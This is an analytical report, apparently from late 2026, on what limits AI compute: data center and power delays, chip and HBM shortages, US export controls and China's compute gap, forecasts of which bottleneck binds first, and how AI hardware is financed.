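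Estimates suggest that companies are building data centers more slowly than they promised, but faster than before. Nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 arrived on time, that year would set a new record of 8 gigawatts. SynMax uses a larger target of 22.6 gigawatts and projects a shortfall of at least 4 gigawatts, or about 18 percent.

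### What three executives said

Construction data can't show whether finished chips are waiting for buildings, so analysts often rely on what executives say. Three of them gave quite different accounts within a year:

| Speaker | Date | Statement | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | About November 1, 2025 | Microsoft was short of powered buildings, not chips | Reassuring people who feared a glut of compute |
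| C.C. Wei, TSMC | January 2026 | Cloud companies said TSMC's chips were the bottleneck, not power | Justifying TSMC's higher spending |
| Hock Tan, Broadcom | September 2, 2026 | Broadcom could ship far more chips, but customers might not deploy them on time | Defending a forecast that some analysts found too cautious |

TechRadar quotes Nadella as complaining of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he says only that a company may end up with such chips if it can't finish buildings near power fast enough. He then says his problem at the time was a lack of "warm shells," meaning buildings ready for chips. The interview is therefore good evidence that Microsoft lacked buildings, but weaker evidence that it had many idle chips.

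According to Stratechery, Wei asked his customers' customers about power, and they told him that they had started planning it five or six years earlier and asked him to concentrate on silicon. Cloud companies have a reason to say this even if power is tight, because they want TSMC to build more fabs. Wei said that TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far.

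*Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Tan expected to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years, but said customers would not necessarily have deployed all 30 gigawatts of them by then. He said deployment could be delayed by unfinished data centers and by the shortage of memory, which Broadcom doesn't supply to its customers.

Nadella and Wei could both be right, even though they spoke less than three months apart and were both describing big cloud companies. Nadella was talking about chips that Microsoft already had or would soon receive, while Wei was explaining why TSMC should build fabs whose output would arrive mainly in 2028 and 2029. A company can be short of buildings this quarter and still expect to be short of chips in two years. The cloud companies that Wei consulted may also have planned their power supply better than Microsoft did.

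Shortages of both kinds can exist at once because each company needs its own chips and its own power:

chips running = min(chips A, power A) + min(chips B, power B) + …

Suppose company A has 3 million chips and enough power for 2 million, while company B has 2 million chips and enough power for 3 million. Together they have 5 million chips and enough power for all of them, but separately they can run only 4 million, because A is short of power and B is short of chips.

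Companies can close such gaps by renting from each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of SpaceX's Colossus 1, and Microsoft as a user of CoreWeave's and Nscale's sites. Renting is harder when the spare space is in the wrong country or lacks the cooling the chips need.

### Ways around a slow grid connection

Generating power on site is often the quickest alternative. When xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and planned to keep them as a backup once the utility upgraded its lines. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days this way (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

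Developers planned about 56 gigawatts of on-site generation for American data centers in 2024 and 2025, according to TrendForce, nearly twice what all the AI chips sold by then would need. Much of it may never be built, because turbines have long waiting lists and need yttrium for their coatings. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue for on-site equipment. Most large campuses still want a grid connection for backup. Gas turbines also pollute the air, and nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in neighborhoods near the Memphis site.

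On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but AI companies can often afford it. Ostrovsky argues that energy is cheap compared with chips, so an operator that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. For the same reason, some companies pay the utility to expand. Meta, for example, is paying the full cost of a power plant that Entergy will dedicate to its data center.

A second approach is to use less power when the grid is busiest. Utilities build for a few hours of peak demand each year, and much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Mother Jones (2025) describes a Duke University study which found that cutting usage by 0.5 percent a year could make room for nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand. Ostrovsky gives 76 gigawatts for a cut of 0.25 percent. For a data center that runs steadily, that is equivalent to shutting down completely for:

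0.0025 × 8,760 hours = about 22 hours a year

Losing 22 hours a year would hurt an operator far less than waiting years for a connection. The obstacles are mostly practical. A training run may need steady power for weeks, and customers expect a service to be available all the time. Many grid operators also don't offer faster connections to customers willing to cut their usage. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers are becoming more willing to be flexible. But spare capacity on the national grid doesn't help a site whose local line is already full.

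Companies can also build abroad. North America's share of the power planned for new sites above 100 megawatts fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and it also tracks large projects in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. But American export rules can limit which chips a company sends to foreign sites, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

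As a fourth option, owners of existing data centers can replace old chips. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips three years newer do about 2.7 times (1.4³) as much work with the same power. But replacing them makes sense only if power is scarcer than chips. While N3 wafers and HBM are in short supply, a company with both a full building and an empty one gets more compute by putting new chips in the empty one and leaving the old chips running.

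A company can also divide training between sites. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky writes that training a frontier model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Fiber-optic cables could link several data centers, each with its own power supply.

### Many delays and no single controller

A data center project can depend on many separate decisions, including air permits. The developer of Oracle's planned Stargate campus in New Mexico wanted to power it with two groups of gas turbines. It asked the state for permits that would keep each group's emissions just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one group could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. After receiving about 7,155 comments, they postponed their decision to July 2026 and ordered a public hearing.

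In April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The State Land Office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027.

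Each of these agencies could delay the campus, but none could stop AI companies from building elsewhere. The same is true of local opposition. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026 (cited in Fortune, 2026). New York's legislature has passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most moratoriums cover places where companies had planned very little. In Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts.

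Opposition would matter more in the states where companies want to build the most. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports that after the November elections the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

With many separate sites, some delays are almost certain, but a complete stop is very unlikely. Suppose 20 sites of equal size each have an independent 40 percent chance of being late for local reasons. On average eight will be late, but the chance that all 20 will be is about one in 90 million. By contrast, a shutdown at TSMC would affect nearly every AI company at once.

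In practice, delays at different sites are not fully independent, because the sites share suppliers. A few manufacturers, including GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric, make much of the heavy electrical equipment, and new factories take two to three years to open. China is the world's largest producer of transformers and other grid equipment, according to NYU DRI. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Chinese manufacturers have quietly been easing the American shortage, and that xAI probably uses some of their equipment.

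China could therefore lengthen the delays by restricting exports of grid equipment. It would have less control than it has over heavy rare earths, because large manufacturers in other countries already make the same products. Data centers that already had their transformers would keep running, but new projects would wait longer for equipment from other countries.

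## How far a shortage of chips holds back AI capability

AI companies use compute in three main ways: experiments that test ideas on many smaller models, the final training run that produces the model they release, and inference, which serves that model to users. A company that can't get enough chips has to decide which of these to cut.

### How developers divide the world's compute

The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

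| Developer | Estimated compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI |
| World total in operation | 12 million to 16 million |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how researchers convert this capacity into a number of chips, using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. Their range is 1.25 million to 2.19 million chips, and a separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it rests partly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity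 Anthropic had.

The rest of the world's compute probably runs smaller companies' models, recommendation systems for social media, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things. A rich developer can therefore keep growing in a shortage by outbidding these users. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. By May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A smaller lab without a long-term contract has to pay the higher price or train less.

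The largest developers can't do this forever. OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent and both kept up that pace, their share after t years would be:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

That gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production, and a global chip shortage would limit them directly.

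### Why the largest training runs suffer last

A final training run needs a lot of chips but uses a small part of a big developer's yearly compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

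Suppose a final training run uses 200,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days (both figures are invented). During those 90 days, the run would use about 11.5 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which is about 3 percent of what that compute could supply in a full year. If a shortage had left OpenAI with a fifth fewer chips, the same run would have used about 14 percent of its compute while it lasted. OpenAI could still have done the run by postponing some experiments or limiting customer use.

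Cutting experiments means fewer improvements in training methods, so a shortage in one year can weaken the next year's models. Turning customers away loses revenue that would have helped pay for more chips. A small lab may have fewer than 200,000 H100-equivalents in total, so the shortage could prevent its largest run.

### From compute to capability

Language models learn by predicting text, and their errors fall in a fairly regular way as training compute rises. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 implies roughly:

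excess error = k × C^(−0.15)

C is the training compute, k is a constant, and the excess error is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best any model could achieve. The formula assumes that developers sensibly balance the size of the model and the amount of training text. Ten times as much compute cuts the excess error by about 29 percent, and halving the excess error takes about 100 times as much compute. Losing half the compute raises the excess error by only 11 percent.

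Small changes in prediction error can make a large difference to what a model can do, so it is often more useful to express a shortage as a delay. If a developer's compute normally quadruples every year, losing half of it sets the developer back six months.

Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute per question and often gives better results. A shortage of inference chips can therefore reduce the quality of the answers customers get, even from a model that has finished training.

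### Better algorithms and cheaper inference

Developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, better methods would make up for the loss of half a developer's training compute after about eight months. But finding better methods through experiments also takes compute, so a long shortage could slow this progress.

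The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the drop was much steeper than this average. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

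Better chips explain only a little of this, since Epoch AI finds that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. That leaves about a tenfold improvement (13 ÷ 1.3) from smaller models, better software and other causes, possibly including lower profit margins. If all of it came from using less compute, a company that lost half its inference chips could be serving the same users at the same quality again in less than four months. This helps only customers who are satisfied with last year's quality, because the best available models are still large and often use a lot of computation per answer.

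Cheaper AI can also increase the demand for chips, because people use more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If each task needs k times less compute and the price falls to match, total demand for compute changes by:

change in demand = k^(ε − 1)

Here ε measures how strongly usage responds to price. A tenfold improvement reduces the demand for compute by 37 percent if ε is 0.8 and increases it by 58 percent if ε is 1.2.

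Evidence from 2026 suggests that demand grew faster than efficiency. GPU rental prices rose while the cost of a given score was falling, and Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute, yet demand for chips still exceeded supply in November. Customers bought more both because a given score cost less and because the models had become more useful, so these figures are not enough to estimate ε.

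### American controls on chips and tools

China offers the best test of how much a chip shortage matters, because it has plenty of electricity but the United States has restricted its access to chips since 2022.

| What the United States restricts | Main rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Ban from October 2022 on chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, tightened in 2023 and 2025 | In force, with case-by-case licenses for the H200 since January 2026 |
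| HBM | Restrictions on sales to China from December 2024 | In force |
| Chipmaking tools | Restrictions from October 2022 on equipment for advanced logic and memory | In force, alongside Dutch and Japanese controls |
| Remote use of accelerators | License requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies above a set amount of compute | In force since November 19, 2026 |

Of the export controls, those on chipmaking tools limit China's own chip industry the most. SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, has no EUV machines, so it is limited to processes in the 5- to 7-nanometer class.

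The accelerator rules have changed the most often. The January policy allowed Nvidia to apply for licenses to sell the H200, a chip from the H100's generation, and Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China's government objected. As of mid-May no H200s had been sold there, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but announced in November that it was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

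The newest rule deals with Chinese companies that rent accelerators in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, gives such customers more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100:

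1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

The threshold is very low compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips in a large AI data center. Data centers that were already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American companies operating there. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect Congress to add further restrictions.

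### How far behind China is in compute

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes these estimates, which were published in October 2026 and come mainly from customs records.

Other estimates are similar after accounting for differences in definition. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and puts their total access at about an eighth of the world's supply.

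The gap is wider between the largest sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these are equal to 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye infer the site's power from its cooling equipment and the likely chips from Huawei's sales. Their range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of it is only 13 percent of Colossus 2. Across China, they found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

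According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, the Chinese site has 18 percent of the American site's power but only 7 percent of its compute, because its chips do about 40 percent as much work per watt. Electricity therefore does not fully explain the difference in compute. The Chinese site also cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2.

Huawei can't quickly close its gap with Nvidia by making more chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. One of the main obstacles is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten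 times as much HBM as China could supply, it would produce only about 11 percent as much.

Domestic chips are on track to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market in 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). Their share is so high because few foreign chips are getting in, not because domestic supply is ample.

Some of the gap is now China's choice. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had more than seven times the compute of Horinger. Beijing was accepting a worse short-term shortage to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology.

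### Why the models are only months behind

The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than the compute figures might suggest. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report by The Information that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in internal discussions in October 2026. This informal estimate comes through two intermediaries, so it is weaker evidence than the compute figures. It could also be too low if American companies have better unreleased models.

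A lag of months does not prove that compute hardly matters. If everyone knows the same training methods, the expected lag is:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and effective compute counts both additional chips and better methods. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 11.2-fold. The sevenfold gap between the two countries' totals then gives a lag of about 10 months, and the 14-fold gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger gives about 13 months. If methods now improve tenfold a year, the sevenfold gap gives a lag of only about six months.

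The actual lag is therefore shorter than this simple model predicts, but not drastically. The field moves so fast that a developer six months behind can have less than a third of the leader's effective compute.

People disagree about what this means for policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats Huawei's weakness as proof that export controls work, and warns that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Brookings considers the attempt to hold China back misguided and thinks it puts American companies' lead in world markets at risk. Chinese models' short lag doesn't settle the argument, because nobody knows how good they would have been with unlimited access to chips.

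### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

Several things could explain why the lag is shorter than expected. One is that Chinese companies bought many chips before export controls restricted them. They could buy A100s legally until October 2022, and they later imported almost $18 billion of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. These H20s provided as much compute as about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), or about a ninth of China's compute at the end of 2025. A stockpile also loses importance quickly, since its share of the world's compute falls by two-thirds in a year when the total triples. Early purchases therefore explain China's position in 2023 and 2024 better than its position in late 2026.

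Smuggling was a larger source of compute for China. Indictments and news investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were allegedly smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for false allegations and undetected cases, and makes a second estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China. Combining the two estimates gives about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected.

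Nanos and colleagues put the total higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. This would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's figure of 945 per megawatt for a typical mix of Nvidia chips. The figure from Nanos and colleagues dates from December 2026, though, so it may include another year of smuggling.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which was generally legal until a new rule in November. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this way in 2026, and that a forecast made before the rule was for 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The amount is plausible, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of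 2025 were available to rent.

The clearest evidence concerns one company, Moonshot AI. Parekh reports that it got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centers, which were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million plan to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Rented chips make only a modest difference to China's total compute. If China's share of the world's compute is an eighth, as ChinaTalk estimates, the gap narrows from about sevenfold to sixfold, and the expected lag from 10 months to 9. But a country's best model depends on how much compute one company can put into one training run, so the national total is a poor guide to it. The hypothetical run of 200,000 H100-equivalents would take only about a tenth of China's compute, so China can attempt some very large runs, though with much less left over for experiments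 and users.

### Learning from rivals, and efficiency

Chinese companies have also trained their models on the answers of better American ones, a method called distillation. The new model learns how a stronger one handles problems, which can spare its developer much of the trial and error that the leading company paid for. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say that both companies now give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and hide a statistical fingerprint in the text.

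The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. By their estimate, distillation therefore shortens the gap by three to six months, enough to explain most of the difference between the actual gap and the 10 months the simple model predicts. The match may be partly coincidence, since both numbers are rough.

China's short lag may also understate how much a worldwide chip shortage would slow progress at the frontier, because Chinese developers could learn through distillation from American companies that had plenty of compute. If chips became scarce for every developer at once, there would be no better-supplied leader to copy.

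Efficiency is another common explanation. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a strong model trained on relatively little compute, and scarcity gives Chinese engineers a good reason to look for savings. But when Chinese companies publish their methods, American companies can use those methods too, on far more chips. Efficiency shortens the lag only if the Chinese companies keep finding savings that their rivals lack or don't use. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a model's quality came from efficient training and how much from distillation.

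Chinese developers are starting to train models on domestic chips as well. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Software has held these chips back. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

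### What benchmarks miss

Benchmarks measure how well models answer a fixed set of questions, not how many people a company can serve or how many agents it can keep running all day. The models of a country short of chips could therefore score well on benchmarks even if the country used far less AI than one with enough chips.

There are signs that a shortage of chips is holding back AI in China. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, though this is partly because Chinese companies often charge less and give some of their models away.

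The popularity of Chinese models shows that they are good and cheap, but it is weak evidence of how much AI China's own chips can support. Parekh notes that Chinese models led in the amount of text processed through OpenRouter in 2026. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and anyone can download many of the Chinese models and run them on Nvidia chips outside China.

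## Are the three limits comparable?

People who say that chip factories and rare earths limit AI as much as data centers do are usually making four claims about each input:

1. AI needs it.
2. A few companies or governments control it.
3. Nobody could replace it in time.
4. Losing it would slow progress in the most advanced AI.

Data centers, the intended standard of comparison, fit this description worst because no company or government controls most of the world's supply.

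### Testing the four claims

AI needs all three inputs, but at different times. A company needs a logic die and HBM each time it adds an accelerator, and it needs powered space for as long as the accelerator runs. Rare earths matter mostly for making more chips, since the accelerator contains almost none.

Control over chip production is concentrated in TSMC, ASML and the three memory companies. China has a similar hold on heavy rare earths, but it is not the only source of the neodymium in factory motors. Nobody has that kind of control over data centers, because a developer turned down in one place can look for another site.

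The time needed to replace a lost supply depends partly on how much AI uses. No other company could replace TSMC's output until new fabs opened. A few modest plants outside China could supply all the yttrium that chipmakers need, though most of those planned will not deliver before 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time to build a very large data center at one to three years. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years.

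The last claim depends on how long the loss continues. Without chip production, the supply of new accelerators would stop within months. Losing Chinese rare earths would take longer to have an effect, because suppliers hold stocks and existing machines keep their magnets. A lack of new power connections usually affects one site or region.

| | Chip factories | Rare earths | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
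| Scarce for AI in late 2026? | Yes, especially HBM and N3 logic | Not directly, though yttrium is scarce outside China | Yes, in many places |
| Who controls supply | TSMC, ASML, three memory companies and their governments | China, especially for heavy rare earths | Many utilities, agencies and equipment makers |
| Lead time | Two to three years for a fab | Larger heavy rare earth supplies due in 2027 or 2028 | One to three years, or longer with a slow grid connection |
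| Stocks | Weeks or months of chips and parts | Probably months, but mostly secret | Some finished buildings waiting for chips |
| Substitutes | Very few | Other motors and slurries, but poor substitutes for yttrium | On-site power, other locations, replacing old chips |
| Effect of loss | No new accelerators | Delays to new machines, then shortages of consumed materials | New accelerators wait in storage |

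In late 2026, all four claims were clearly true only of chip factories. The fourth is uncertain for rare earths, because no cutoff has yet been severe enough to show how long chipmakers could manage without them. The second is false for data centers. A shortage of them can slow AI, but nobody could impose one on the whole world.

### Forecasts of what would run out first

In 2024 most analysts worried more about power than about chips. That year, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether developers could keep quadrupling the computation in their largest training runs each year. It considered power, chips, training data and the "latency wall," a minimum training time caused by delays in moving data between chips. It did not consider rare earths.

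The study estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow in 2030. The table converts its figures into multiples of the computation that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023:

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power at linked American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
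| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or their equivalent) | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | Not applicable | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Fourfold growth would lead to a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which the study considered likely to be possible. Its power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 16,000 H100s at 1,700 watts each, or 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much computation. But the study expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler number formats to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

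27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = about 5,600 megawatts

The study rounded this to 6 gigawatts. It projected that American AI data centers would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, and assumed that the best-supplied company would control a third of that and use 80 percent of its share for one run. That gives about 8 gigawatts, only a little more than the run would need.

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably become a limit first, followed by chips, but its estimated ranges overlap so much that this order is far from certain. It also considered power "more malleable," because the energy industry is less concentrated and could expand greatly with three to five years' notice.

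The study's assumption that a company could use 80 percent of its compute for its largest run now looks too generous. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the share were only a third, the study's middle estimate for chips would fall from 45,000 times GPT-4 to about 19,000, which is still enough for the expected run. But the middle estimate for power would fall from 8 gigawatts to a little over 3, which is not enough.

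*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), based on data from more than 500 systems, also pointed to power as the likely constraint. If the trends it found continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that companies seemed likely to get the chips and the money but might not get the power.

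Both chips and power have since grown faster than the 2024 study expected. It calculated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 for one company to have enough for the expected training run. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in the fall of 2027. The chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 gigawatts worldwide. If power was divided between countries the way compute was, American sites accounted for about 22 gigawatts of that, already most of what the study expected for 2030.

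The obstacles have changed too. The study assumed that around 20 percent of leading-edge wafers would go to data center GPUs and that wafers were unlikely to be the main problem. By 2026, SemiAnalysis expected AI to take 86 percent of N3 output in 2027. Power equipment has also become harder to get. The study put the wait for a transformer at up to two years, but in 2026 the wait from several big manufacturers was three to four years. Developers still added power quickly, partly by generating it on site, while Nvidia said that a shortage of components was limiting its sales. The 2024 ranking was therefore reasonable for its time but is a poor guide to late 2026.

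The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February, a month before SemiAnalysis described the N3 shortage. It estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, these models could use about 3,000 times as much training compute as in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues conclude from existing analyses that this growth is technically feasible without reaching fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy production.

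"Technically feasible" is a weaker claim than "likely." Bengio and colleagues also say there is little evidence on whether chip manufacturing, energy production and investment can keep pace. In one of their four scenarios for 2030, progress slows as companies run short of hardware, infrastructure, natural resources, data and energy.

Fivefold growth would also require the largest runs to double their share of the world's compute each year if the total grows 2.5-fold annually. If the largest run used 2 percent of the total (an invented figure), the largest run five years later would need 64 percent, unless developers made runs longer or used their chips more efficiently. Some forecasters therefore expect a slowdown before 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029.

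### Whether money runs out first

AI companies could also run out of money before they run out of chips or power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examines this possibility, taking Anthropic as an example. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centers and hardware, although its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced almost $50 billion of debt linked to the plan.

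About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the hardware, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays investors from the lease payments. Broadcom has agreed to cover some of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom helps make the TPUs, so it benefits when Anthropic uses more of them.

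The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with a total of 1.43 gigawatts for computing hardware. Their owners lease them to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Investors took some of the risk themselves, lending $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent interest without a guarantee from Broadcom. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, has a rate of 5.75 percent. At 8.5 percent, interest on that $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. The guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates, because the guaranteed investors are also first in line for repayment.

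Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the first limit in the near term. Investors agreed to much of the borrowing when Anthropic was much smaller, before its revenue rose sharply in 2026. But Anthropic is one successful company, and its suppliers guaranteed most of the debt for the chips. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic and the companies backing its debt could all get into trouble at once.

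The amounts are also growing quickly. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the hardware alone for 20 gigawatts would cost about $690 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would make them more reliant on borrowing.

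Money could become the main limit once the top developers use most of the world's compute. Epoch AI calculates that for these developers to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry's investment would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### A six-month halt

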